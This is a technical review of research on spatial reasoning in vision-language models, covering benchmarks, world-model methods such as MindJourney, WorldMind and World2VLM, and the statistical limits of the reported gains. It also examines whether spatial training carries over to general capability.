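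*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a benchmark built from 288 videos of real homes, offices and factories. After watching a video, a model answers questions such as how many metres separate the keyboard from the TV. A numerical answer earns a tenth of the marks for each of ten error limits, from 5% to 50%, that it stays within. An answer of 2.5 metres for a true distance of 3 metres is off by about 17%, so it stays within seven of the limits and scores 70%. People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions. They scored 94% to 100% on layout and on the order in which objects appeared, and lost most of their marks on measurements.

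*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindCube, a test that gives a model a few photos of one place taken from different positions. In one example, a plant in one photo hides a tissue box and a bottle of hand sanitizer, and the model has to work out from the other photos that they are behind it. GPT-5 scored 47.6% in 2025, compared with about 32% for guessing, and well below people. It got 93% of the questions right when the camera had only turned on the spot, but 34% when the camera had moved around a central object.

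Scores on VSI-Bench have risen quickly. In 2024 the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 33 points below people. *WorldMind* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 57.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and 71.1% after it was trained to use a world model. The higher score is not far from the human average, but the trained model still got only 55.4% on route planning, a type of question people rarely miss.

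A correct answer doesn't always show that a model understands the scene. In *Spatial-IQ*, Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) had models count the identical objects in a stack, including hidden ones that must be there to support the rest. The best models often gave the right total but failed on simpler questions about the same stack, such as how many columns or layers it had. People's answers to these questions were much more consistent with their totals.

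### Predicting a scene after a change

Suppose a robot has to fetch an envelope from under a book that has a cup on it. The robot needs to predict that sliding the book will also move the cup. *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, October 2026) tests this kind of prediction with 3,862 questions about 182 scanned indoor scenes. The model gets photos from before a change and a description of the change, but not photos of the result. In some questions, one object moves, turns or disappears. In others, the whole layout rotates. A third group leaves the scene unchanged, which measures how well the model understands the original scene.

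People scored 87.2%, while guessing would score 25.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best of the 21 models with 58.0%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 56.7% and Qwen3.7-Plus with 55.3%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 38.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.7%. The researchers did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap between people and the best models of late 2026 may be smaller than 29 points.

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 67.1% on unchanged scenes and 69.4% when the whole layout rotated, but only 45.3% when one object changed. Rotating everything keeps the objects in the same arrangement, but when one object moves, the model has to update some relations and keep the rest, as the robot with the cup would.

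Six models trained specifically for spatial tasks scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, little or no better than guessing. One of them, Cambrian-S-7B, scores 67.5% on VSI-Bench. Li and colleagues conclude that existing spatial training does not carry over to updating a scene. But the test's format may partly explain the low scores. Three of the six also scored only about 25% on unchanged scenes, so they had trouble simply combining several photos into one layout. Either way, a high score on one spatial test is poor evidence of general spatial ability.

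### Looking around inside a world model

One way to use a world model is to let the vision-language model explore a photo before answering. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling with World Models for Spatial Reasoning*, introduced a method called MindJourney, which works as follows:

1. The world model renders what a camera would see after short movements from the photo's viewpoint. With steps of 25 cm and turns of 10 degrees, repeating each of three actions (forward, left turn, right turn) up to three times gives nine new views.
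2. The vision-language model scores each view for how much it helps to answer the question, and for whether it is worth exploring further from there.
3. The system saves the most helpful views and continues from the most promising ones, for up to three rounds.
4. The vision-language model answers the question using the original photo and the saved views.

Neither model needs retraining for the task. With a world model that the researchers had trained for these movements, GPT-4.1 rose from 67.3% to 82.6% on SAT-Real, and OpenAI's o1 rose from 74.6% to 84.7%, which is 15 more correct answers out of 150. With Stable Virtual Camera, a publicly available world model, o1 reached only 77.3%, a gain of four answers, and its accuracy at noticing whether an object had moved fell from 82.6% to 65.2%. This may be because the world model renders new viewpoints of a scene but has no information about which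 objects moved.

"Scaling" in the paper's title means using more computing power for each question, which did not always help. In tests with GPT-4o on real photos, accuracy peaked after two rounds and fell slightly after the third, but on simulated rooms it kept rising. The world model was trained mainly on simulated interiors, so its pictures of real places became unreliable as the imagined camera moved further away.

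In *Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling*, Jha (2025) tried to improve how systems select among views imagined by a world model. The method checks small, specific claims about each view instead of relying on one overall judgement. This helped on SAT-Real, but on MMSI-Bench, a harder test with several images per question, no method of selecting views gave consistent gains. Jha suspects that the imagined views lack the fine detail these questions require.

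### Using the latents instead of the pictures

WorldMind gives a vision-language model the latents that a world model computes before rendering a view, rather than the rendered image. Wang and colleagues argue that turning latents into pixels, which the vision-language model must then encode again, loses information about geometry. Their world model, Stable Virtual Camera, is an image generator, unlike LeCun's architecture.

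The researchers first trained a small adapter network to convert the latents into a form that Qwen3-VL-8B can use. They then fine-tuned Qwen on 10,000 worked examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, in which each step of reasoning ends with a camera movement and the world model returns the latents for the new view. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. Besides rewarding correct answers, they gave each step a reward of

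r = a × s × ΔV

Here ΔV is the change in the estimated probability that the model will answer correctly. The factor a measures whether the camera movement matched the one the model had written down, and s measures how closely the imagined latents match those of the true view. If a step raises the estimated probability of a correct answer from 50% to 70%, with a = 1 and s = 0.8, it earns 0.16. The same step would earn nothing if the model had written "turn left" and then turned right. The model scored 70.2% on VSI-Bench with these step rewards, compared with 68.1% when only the final answer was rewarded.

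| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | With WorldMind | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 57.4% | 71.1% | 13.7 | 24% |
| MMSI-Bench | 29.4% | 43.4% | 14.0 | 48% |
| MindCube-Tiny, a 1,050-question subset | 40.9% | 59.2% | 18.3 | 45% |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 16.0%. The three gains in their tables average 15.3 percentage points, and the relative gains average 39%, so the reported figure is in percentage points and slightly higher than the tables imply.

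A smaller experiment compared different ways of helping the model. Averaged over the three tests, Qwen scored 42.6% on its own, 42.1% with longer written reasoning, 48.5% with rendered pictures, and 50.0% with latents. Adding a world model helped much more than longer reasoning, but replacing the pictures with latents added only 1.5 points. This modestly supports LeCun's objection to pixels.

### World2VLM, step by step

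Both methods run a world model every time someone asks a question. *World2VLM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) instead used a world model only to make training examples for a vision-language model. This is called distillation, with the world model as the teacher and the vision-language model as the student. The student was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model from the same family as the one in WorldMind.

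The researchers started with 8,803 images, about three-quarters of them frames from real indoor videos and the rest from simulated rooms. For each image, they picked a camera movement, such as going forward 1.8 metres and turning left 50 degrees, and had the teacher generate the views along the way. They paired the original image with the most distant usable view, so that the student would have to reason about a large change. Because they had chosen the movement, they knew the right answer to questions about it.

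From these pairs, they made 103,097 training examples in two directions:

- In the 61,427 inverse examples, the student sees both views and works out the movement. It might have to say how many degrees the camera turned.
- In the 41,670 forward examples, the student learns the movement and judges its consequences or checks whether it fits the pictures. Given the position of a chair in the first view, it might have to say whether the chair disappears after the camera moves forward 5.5 metres.

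Fine-tuning changed only the student's language side, so the student learned to make better use of information that its frozen visual encoder already supplied. Reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples followed. The student gave four answers to each question, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. For a question about distance, the correct format earned 0.10, the right direction 0.35 and an accurate number up to 0.55. If the camera had moved forward 4.3 metres, the answer "move forward 3.3 meters" would earn about 0.94.

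The researchers repeated the experiment with two teachers. Stable Virtual Camera follows the requested camera position closely but sometimes warps objects. HY-WorldPlay, a video model that responds to actions, makes cleaner pictures but can follow the movement less exactly. They also adapted MindJourney's method to the same Qwen model so they could compare using a world model during training with using one at answer time.

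| Version | SAT-Real | SAT, simulated | VSI-Bench | MindCube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.67% | 39.60% | 33.00% | 29.26% | 36.63% |
| World model at answer time | 31.33% | 51.75% | 37.68% | 33.85% | 38.65% |
| Stable Virtual Camera, fine-tuning only | 64.00% | 50.00% | 39.84% | 33.14% | 46.75% |
| Stable Virtual Camera, with reinforcement learning | 72.67% | 59.20% | 41.55% | 34.86% | 52.07% |
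| HY-WorldPlay, fine-tuning only | 68.66% | 57.20% | 38.63% | 36.57% | 50.27% |
| HY-WorldPlay, with reinforcement learning | 69.33% | 65.20% | 39.07% | 36.85% | 52.61% |

Using the world model at answer time raised the average score by 2.02 points but lowered the SAT-Real score by 13.34 points. MindJourney had worked well on SAT-Real with GPT-4.1 and o1. A small model may not be good enough at telling which generated views are accurate, so inaccurate ones lead it to wrong answers.

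Training helped on all four tests, but very unevenly. With HY-WorldPlay, almost 80% of the total gain came from the two SAT tests, whose questions most resemble the training examples.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts of the training data removed, using the first teacher and no reinforcement learning. Training on forward examples alone gave an average score of 43.44% and inverse examples alone gave 41.46%, compared with 46.75% for both. Inverse examples helped more on SAT-Real, and forward examples helped more on simulated SAT, where training on inverse examples alone left the score slightly below the original model's. Real images alone gave an average of 42.20% and simulated images alone gave 42.67%. Leaving out half of the mixture may also have reduced the number of training examples, so part of the full mixture's benefit could come from its size.

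Scores rose quickly with the first examples and then flattened well before 100,000, so making many more examples of the same kind would probably add little.

### What 150 questions can show

The SAT-Real scores come from a small test, so they are less precise than they look. The percentages for its five categories are consistent with category sizes of 23, 23, 34, 37 and 33 questions, which add up to the 150 that Ray and colleagues report. The increase from 44.67% to 72.67% means 109 correct answers instead of 67.

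If the 150 questions are a random sample of all the questions someone could ask, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √[0.727 × 0.273/150] ≈ 0.036

A score near 73% therefore has a standard error of about 3.6 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 80%. The gain of 28 points is about five times its standard error, even if we treat the two scores as independent, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain it. But the difference between the two teachers, 72.67% and 69.33%, is only five answers, which is very little evidence about which is better.

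Scores for single categories are even less reliable. After reinforcement learning, the first student answered all 23 questions about camera movement correctly, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 85%. On questions about taking another person's perspective, it answered 19 of 33 correctly, compared with 16 for the original model. The score for predicting the consequences of an action fell from 75.68% after fine-tuning to 67.57% after reinforcement learning, which is also a difference of three answers.

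The answer-time version scored 35.00% on camera movement, but no number of correct answers out of 23 gives that percentage. The researchers may have scored it on a different set of questions, so the 13-point drop on SAT-Real is less certain than a standard error alone would indicate.

The original Qwen model also scored below chance on the simulated part of SAT, with 39.60% where guessing should score 50%. If that part had 500 questions, as in the MindJourney experiments, the score is more than four standard errors below chance. The model must have systematically chosen wrong answers or given answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Zhang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning made the student answer more often in the expected short form, so some of the improvement on SAT may come from learning the answer format. The final SAT-Real score is about 28 points above the original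 model's score but about 23 points above guessing.

The MindCube gain is the least certain. The trained students' scores correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on the test's 1,050-question subset. The original model's 29.26% doesn't, but it matches the score that MindCube's creators published for the full test of 21,154 questions. If the World2VLM researchers took it from there, the before and after scores come from different sets of questions. Wang and colleagues' MindCube paper also reports 37.81% on the subset for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model with no extra training, which is higher than either World2VLM student's score.

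### Whether the world model causes the gain

A fair test of World2VLM would compare its student with a second one trained on the same questions but with real pairs of pictures. Most of the starting images came from ScanNet, a collection of indoor videos with recorded camera positions, so the researchers could have paired real frames and calculated the movement between them. World2VLM reports no such comparison, so its results show that training on camera movements helps, but not that a world model has to generate the pictures. A world model would still be useful for making examples where nobody has recorded camera positions.

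Training without a learned world model has produced gains of similar size. The rows below differ in model, training data and test, so they can be compared only roughly.

| Training | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from a conventional simulator | LLaVA-1.5-13B | SAT-Real | 41.6% | 54.9% |
| Questions from a conventional simulator | LLaVA-Video-7B | SAT-Real | 53.5% | 63.4% |
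| World2VLM, fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SAT-Real | 44.7% | 64.0% or 68.7% |
| Drawing a map, then reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MindCube-Tiny | 37.8% | 61.3% |
| WorldMind | Qwen3-VL-8B | MindCube-Tiny | 40.9% | 59.2% |
| Questions calculated from 3D scans | Qwen3-VL-4B | SpaceCast-Bench | 34.0% | 65.7% |

The first two rows come from Ray and colleagues. A conventional simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a program can write the questions and answers without errors. Ray and colleagues' gains were smaller than World2VLM's, but they started with older models. Adding more training questions soon stopped helping when all of them were about fixed scenes, but kept improving performance when some were about movement.

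For MindCube, Wang and colleagues used fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning to train a model to write down a bird's-eye map of the scene and reason about it. Its score rose by 23.5 points, more than WorldMind's gain, but it was trained on the same kind of questions as the test. Fine-tuning on questions similar to the test's also raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SpaceCast-Bench from 34.0% to 65.7%, above every commercial model tested. However, the model's average on six other benchmarks rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, and its MindCube score fell slightly. When Li and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on their own questions, the MindCube score rose from 31.2% to 45.2%. A small model can therefore improve a lot on MindCube without a world model or training on MindCube's own questions.

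The evidence that WorldMind's world model helps is stronger on MMSI-Bench, where WorldMind gained 14.0 points, than on VSI-Bench. Fine-tuning on the SpaceCast-Bench questions added about one point on MMSI-Bench, and Cambrian-S-7B, which had extensive spatial training but no world model, scored 25.9%, below ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B. On VSI-Bench, Cambrian-S comes within 3.6 points of WorldMind. But WorldMind was also trained on worked solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, and some of the gain may come from those. Testing a version trained on the same solutions without latents would help to separate their effect from the world model's.

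In the MindCube experiments, a small model gained little from accurate spatial information without further training. It was given extra real photos taken between the original viewpoints, which were as accurate as any world model's output could be. Its score rose only from 37.81% to 37.90% with one extra photo and didn't rise at all with two. When it was given a correct map instead, its score fell to 32.00% if it answered directly. If it reasoned first, it scored 41.43% with the map and 40.48% without it.

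Li and colleagues gave models a text description of the original scene's 3D layout, taken from the scan, and stronger models gained much more from it. Commercial models improved by an average of 30.7 points and general-purpose open models by 10.9, while models with special spatial training scored 3.3 points lower. Generated pictures or videos of the scene after the change had much smaller and less consistent effects, even though an accurate picture of the result should make the question easier.

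The researchers examined the generated pictures for 600 questions to find out why. Among wrong answers, 80.3% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Edit had faults such as missing or deformed objects, compared with 38.3% of those from GPT-image-2, a better generator. With GPT-image-2, the models therefore had a usable picture for most of the questions they got wrong, so better image generation would fix only part of the problem.

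The comparison with 3D descriptions is somewhat unfair to world models, because the descriptions come from the same measurements the researchers used to calculate the correct answers, while a world model has to guess what it can't see. Still, the comparison suggests that commercial models can reason about space fairly well once they know where everything is, and that their main difficulty is recovering the layout from pictures. World models that output explicit 3D scenes, such as those from World Labs, address this difficulty more directly than video generators do, but they would have to recover the layout from a few photos almost as accurately as a scanner measures it.

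None of these experiments made a world model larger while keeping everything else the same, so they provide little evidence about whether scaling would help. Different world models led to different results, but neither of World2VLM's teachers was better on every test. Their averages after reinforcement learning were only half a point apart.

### From small models to the largest ones

The largest gains from training with a world model were in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Small models start with low scores, so a company's best model might not benefit as much. World2VLM reached 72.67% on SAT-Real, about what o1 had already scored without a world model or special spatial training.

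Newer small models have also improved a great deal on their own. World2VLM reports a VSI-Bench score of 33.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and WorldMind reports 57.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Different teams measured these scores, and the models differ slightly in size, but the 24-point difference is nearly three times World2VLM's largest gain on that test. A method that adds 8 points to one generation of models may add nothing to the next if the newer models have already learned the same skill from other data.

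WorldMind is evidence against such a pessimistic view, because it started with the newer Qwen model and still gained 13.7 points on VSI-Bench. MindJourney also helped o1, a leading model at the time. Both results suggest that a world model can supply something that general training missed. But when Li and colleagues gave generated views to models from 2026, the benefits were small and inconsistent.

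WorldMind feeds latents directly into the network, so outsiders generally can't apply it to the leading commercial models. They can add rendered views at answer time, but that approach has had the least consistent results so far. Only the companies can find out whether their largest models would gain from training with latents or with a world model as teacher.

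## Whether spatial gains carry over to general capability

A vision-language model that gets better at predicting what the other side of a room looks like is useful to a robotics company. For world models to lead to superintelligence, the improvement also has to carry over to non-spatial problems. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

Gains on one spatial task can carry over to tasks that are more or less similar to it. Near transfer is improvement on other spatial tests, as when a model that gets better at judging distances in a video also gets better at imagining how a sheet of paper folds. Middle transfer is improvement on tasks that use spatial reasoning for another purpose, such as controlling a robot arm or reading a diagram. Far transfer is improvement in mathematics, programming, science and reasoning about text. Only far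 transfer would show that a model has become more capable in general.

Most studies of this topic use a vision-language model rather than a world model. They train it on spatial questions and then test it on other tasks. This evidence is indirect because a world model trained on millions of videos could also learn about materials, people, and cause and effect, which questions about the position of a sofa don't cover.

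### Other spatial tests

*Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He et al., 2025) divides spatial puzzles into four groups, based on whether they concern the shape of one object or the relations between objects, and whether solving them requires imagining movement. For example, folding a flat pattern into a cube changes one object, while fitting loose pieces together moves several. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which World2VLM also trained, on more than 12,000 generated questions about 3D shapes. Its score on their own test rose from 26.1% to 47.0%, compared with about 25% for guessing and 76.8% for people.

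When a model was trained on one group of puzzles at a time, most of the gain stayed in that group. Training on fitting 3D pieces together raised the score on finding hidden shapes by 3.9 points, but training on hidden shapes made the model much worse at fitting pieces together. These models seem to have several separate spatial skills, and training one can damage another.

In *MultihopSpatial*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on questions that combine up to three conditions, such as which rectangular object in front of a seated person is farthest away. The model had to choose an answer and draw a box around the object. Neither team trained a world model, and both tested their models on five spatial benchmarks made by other researchers.

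| Model | Training questions | Gain on the matching test | Gains on five other spatial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Spatial-DISE | 20.9 points | 1.5, 3.3, 3.5, 4.0 and 12.2 |
| SpaceOm | Spatial-DISE | 15.4 points | 1.5, 2.7, 2.7, 5.4 and 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MultihopSpatial | 25.1 points | 0.2, 0.4, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.8 |

The average gains on the other tests were 4.9, 3.7 and 1.2 points, or 5% to 24% of the gain on the matching test, so near transfer does occur but is weak. The 12.2-point gain is less impressive given that Qwen started six points below SpaceOm on that benchmark and both models finished at about 34%. World2VLM and the training on SpaceCast-Bench questions also produced large gains on familiar kinds of question and much smaller gains on others.

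Training can even fail to transfer between two questions about the same picture. Rim and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to count stacked objects, giving it only pictures and correct totals. Its accuracy rose from 2.9% to 40.1%, but it never correctly answered how many layers a stack had, and it answered 88% of the simpler questions by repeating the total. They trained another version to write out the intermediate counts before giving the total, then rewarded it for correct totals. It reached 62.6% and also answered most questions about intermediate counts correctly. Some of the narrowness in these studies may therefore come from training on answers alone, which different training could fix.

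### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) looked inside the models to see where spatial gains come from. Their test pictures contain only a pattern of blue dots and a red copy that is shifted, rotated or resized. A typical question is which way the red dots should move to line up with the blue ones. Four open models scored between 47% and 52%, about the same as guessing, while three leading commercial models scored between 77% and 83%. Untrained people scored at least 84% on seven of the eight question types.

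The open models had the information they needed but didn't use it to choose an answer. A probe like those in the Othello experiments could read the direction of movement from the vision encoder about 84% of the time. It could still do so at the last layer of the language part, just before the model gave a wrong answer. The language part could also do the reasoning. When the researchers gave one model the dots' coordinates as text, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 47% to 89%.

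Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised accuracy by 25 to 35 points, while more than quadrupling the size of one model raised its score by only 3.6 points. The accuracy of the vision-encoder probe changed by less than one point, so the models' vision had hardly improved. Training only the early and middle layers of the language part produced at least 96% of the gain from training all of it, while training only the last layers produced at most 17%. Gazak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps the models use visual information they already extract to produce the answer.

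The new routes transferred poorly to tasks that differed from the training data. Training on an ordinary grid lowered one model's accuracy on questions about a circular grid from 51% to 26%, because the model answered "left" or "up" when those weren't among the choices. Changing the colours of the dots lowered accuracy by 11 to 30 points in three of the four models. Training only on rotation didn't improve rotation at all. Rotation was also the hardest movement to read from the vision encoders with probes, so this may be a case where a model does need better perception.

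*Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) found similarly limited changes when a language model learns to use images. The researchers split the model's activations into more than a million features, or recurring patterns, and looked for ones that respond to images and had changed direction substantially. About 5% qualified, and some of those became active mainly for questions about position. The share depends on the threshold for a substantial change.

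If spatial training mostly connects a model's existing perception to its answers, it creates little new knowledge that could help with other subjects. World2VLM's gain may come partly from such a connection, since its vision encoder was frozen. A world model trained on video could still supply physical knowledge that the encoder lacks and a picture of dots doesn't contain, such as how far a glass slides after a push. These experiments don't test whether that knowledge would help with other subjects.

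### Robots and diagrams

Lee and colleagues also tested middle transfer by training two robot policies on the same robot data, one starting from the original Qwen model and one from their spatially trained version. On CALVIN, where a simulated arm has to carry out five instructions in a row, spatial training raised the average number completed from 3.75 to 3.98. On LIBERO, another simulated benchmark, it raised the success rate from 35.8% to 40.0%.

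The improved policy's advantage on CALVIN grew along the sequence, from 0.6 points on the first instruction to 7.0 points on the fifth. After the first instruction, the original policy completed each one it attempted about 90% of the time, and the improved policy about 92%. This small difference compounds because a robot that fails one instruction doesn't get to try the next. The growing advantage therefore doesn't require any improvement in long-range planning.

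This is decent evidence that training on spatial questions can help a robot, although the gain is small. The gain may come more from finding objects than from reasoning about them, because the training rewarded the model for drawing accurate boxes around objects, and a robot that locates a cup precisely is more likely to grasp it.

*SWAM* (2026) trains a world model that predicts video and robot actions together. It found that robot control generalized better when training preserved the links between language and video that the model had already learned, and added links to actions. This supports the hope that predicting video prepares a model for physical work. Agents that practise on a world model's rollouts also get better at acting, but mainly in the kind of environment the model simulates.

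Transfer might also run the other way, from acting to spatial reasoning. Rim and colleagues compared VLA-0, a model trained on recordings of robot movements, with the vision-language model it was built from. VLA-0 counted stacked objects correctly 4.2% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the original model and 82.1% for people. Rim and colleagues suggest that learning to act may have helped, but this is very weak evidence because it comes from one pair of models that both scored close to zero. VLA-0 was also no better than the original at inferring hidden objects, and slightly worse on some other measures.

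The most relevant results for diagrams come from the 2D puzzles in Spatial-DISE. Huang and colleagues found that practice at fitting 3D pieces together improved performance on a wide range of these puzzles. Practice at static 3D puzzles helped little and sometimes hurt. Practice at folding and rotating 3D objects helped with 2D rotation but hurt performance on simpler 2D puzzles. Among the outside benchmarks, scores rose less on those further from the training tasks, which mix spatial reasoning with general language or diagrams, than on those about viewpoints and 3D shapes.

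### General ability after spatial training

Researchers who improve a model's spatial reasoning don't always check what happens to its other abilities. *Towards a Data-Centric Understanding of Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Mallahnezhad, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 works that offer spatial training data. Twenty of them compared the trained model with a matched control to test whether it had kept its general ability with images and language. At least one of the other eight reported general scores, but compared them with a different model's scores rather than those of the model it had started from. Only ten of the 28 used a main spatial test that was independent of the process that produced their training data, so some of the reported spatial gains may also reflect familiarity with the format.

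General scores sometimes fell after spatial training. After training on a spatial dataset called SPAR, a model's score on MME, a general test of image understanding, fell from 2,323 to 2,163. A matched control model scored 2,186, so most of the drop probably came from something other than the spatial data. Training on RoboSpatial, a robotics dataset, lowered the MME cognition score from 305.4 to 293.2, while the other general scores stayed level or rose. These losses are small, and a developer could probably reduce them by mixing in ordinary training data.

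But preserving general ability is a much weaker result than improving it. If a model scores 60% in mathematics both before and after spatial training, the training neither did harm nor produced far transfer. SIMA 2's larger losses in mathematics, coding and science after it learned to play games are more direct evidence against far transfer.

### Visual mechanisms in text reasoning

Training on images affects how some models reason about text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by disabling part of a model's internal code while it answered questions without pictures.

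Inside a network, each word corresponds to a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers averaged these points for text and for images and drew a line v between the two averages. They then removed the part of each point h that lies along that line:

h ← h − α(h · v)v

Here v has length 1 and α sets how much to remove. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4). The model loses whatever it had encoded along v and keeps the rest.

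Removing this line from Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images in one shared vocabulary, lowered its accuracy on following written directions by 27.6 points, while its accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. Removing random lines didn't have this effect. Removing the same line from a related model trained only on text lowered accuracy on the written directions by only 2.0 points. Training on images therefore seems to have created a mechanism in Chameleon that the model also uses to reason about space in text. However, a text-only Qwen model already had a similar mechanism, and training on images strengthened it.

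Performance on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed the same after the intervention, but BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images, lost 53.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 25.2 points on a test of logic. Zhang and colleagues think the intervention was too strong in that case to affect only spatial reasoning. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the intervention also lowered performance on some tasks that were supposed to be non-spatial. In a larger Qwen model, the mechanism also helped track which object had which visual property, such as colour.

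These results show which mechanisms a model relies on, but not whether training on images made it better. A model that does worse when a mechanism is removed might have done just as well if it had learned a different one from the start. The results are also weak evidence against far transfer through other mechanisms, since the researchers removed only one line or a few at a time. They do suggest that the mechanisms most closely tied to images matter mainly for spatial reasoning and contribute little to mathematics in most of these models.

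### Games, video and better text prediction

There is also some evidence for far transfer. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that training a model on games improved its answers to mathematics questions. But learning to play a game well is different from learning to predict its next state. The practice may also have taught the model to work through its options carefully, which would help with mathematics whether or not the games were spatial.

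Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing world-model training in *Beyond Language Modeling*. The team, which includes LeCun, trained models from scratch so that no earlier language training could influence the result. One model learned from 520 billion tokens of text. Another learned from the same amount of text plus an equal amount of video without captions, and had to predict each frame from the frames before it.

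The researchers measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The model trained on both video and text had slightly lower perplexity than the text-only model on ordinary web text, but slightly higher perplexity on a separate collection of notes. Adding captioned pictures hurt more than adding video, perhaps because captions read so differently from other writing.

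These results show that a model can learn from video without losing much of its ability with language. If text is running out, as Tong and colleagues argue, developers could keep adding video. The results are much weaker evidence that video improves reasoning. The model with video processed about twice as many tokens, so it used roughly twice the compute. Perplexity on web text is also a poor measure of mathematical ability. The video ran at only one frame per second, so a glass that falls for 0.4 seconds could be on the table in one frame and in pieces in the next.

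Tong and colleagues found clearer transfer in the opposite direction. Their models learned to predict the view after a navigation command mainly from general training, including ordinary video, and needed little navigation data. If this holds at larger scales, the company with the best general model may also get a good world model at little extra cost.

### Learning from sequences with no world behind them

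If training on video improves a model's reasoning about text, the gain may not come from learning physics. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can get better at predicting real text, images and sound without learning from any of them.

They started with two small networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and the other network, the learner, predicts each byte of their output. The generator gets a reward when a sequence would move the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving, which favours sequences that build on what the learner has already learned. Rewarding the generator for output that is hard to predict would not work, because it could just produce random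 bytes, which the learner could never learn to predict.

Within 512 rounds, the generator was writing programs that produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. A search of 164 million random programs found none that did.

They then tested the learner on real data. Its prediction error fell steadily as they used more compute, along the same kind of curve as in the scaling laws for world models. This pattern held for English text, images, speech and melodies, with exponents comparable to those of models trained directly on such data. DNA was an exception. The learner could also work out a rule, such as reversing a string, from a few examples without further training. The researchers did use real text and DNA to choose settings like the learning rate, which gave the system a little indirect information about the real world.

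Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by separating universal structure from contingent information. Universal structure, such as repetition, recursion and hierarchy, occurs in many kinds of sequence, while contingent information depends on the particular world the data came from. A program can simulate gravity of any strength, but only data from our world can show that falling objects near the ground speed up by 9.8 metres per second every second. Self-play can supply the universal structure but not the contingent facts, so the error that more compute can't remove is higher than with real data.

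A system can learn general prediction skills without watching the physical world, which weakens the claim that all intelligence has to start there. But a robot or a scientist needs contingent facts as well, and the researchers say these have to come from interaction with the world. According to Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, self-play also helped a model learn faster when it later trained on real data. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) had reported a similar benefit from randomly generated sequences. Self-play may therefore be more useful as preparation for real data than as a replacement for it.

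All of the self-play models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so GPT-3 was at least 7,000 times as large. Sequences from hand-designed grammars, another kind of artificial data, led to better predictions of text and code than self-play did, while self-play was better for images, music and speech. Nobody knows yet whether self-play would still help a model large enough to solve mathematics problems.

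### Why correlated scores don't show transfer

Models that do well on spatial tests often do well on general ones too. This does not by itself show that spatial gains transfer, because newer and larger models tend to have more compute, more varied data and better training in reasoning, any of which could improve both scores.

To tell whether spatial training improves other abilities, we have to compare the same model with and without it. Scores can correlate across models even when the training has no effect on other abilities. Suppose a company releases three models with spatial scores of 30%, 50% and 70% and mathematics scores of 40%, 60% and 80%, a perfect correlation. The company then gives the middle model extra spatial training, which raises its spatial score to 70% but leaves its mathematics score at 60%. Across all four models, the correlation is still 0.85.

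Better general reasoning can also raise spatial scores. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of Doubao 1.5, a commercial vision-language model. The version with extra training in reasoning scored 61.9% on fitting pieces together, about the same as people, while the ordinary version scored 31.0%. The researchers observed that the reasoning version solved these puzzles by comparing edges and angles step by step, so better general reasoning probably improved its score.

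Comparisons within one family of models can be misleading for similar reasons. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the InternVL models became much better at locating objects at 38 billion parameters, and the share of questions they both answered and located correctly rose from 5.2% to 27.4%. But the 38-billion-parameter model also had a vision encoder about 20 times as large as the smaller models' encoders, so the gain may have come from the encoder rather than the larger language part.

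### A comparison with matched compute

None of the studies above uses non-spatial tasks to compare equal-compute models with and without world-model training. Such an experiment would train several models with the same design and total compute. Each would spend half its compute on the same text, and the use of the other half would vary between models.

| Second half of the compute | What the model adds to the experiment |
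|---|---|
| Predicting video from earlier frames and actions | The world-model training under test |
| More text | Shows whether video is worth the text it replaces |
| The same video with the actions shuffled | Shows whether learning what actions cause makes a difference |
| Sequences from self-generated programs | Shows whether any benefit depends on the physical world |

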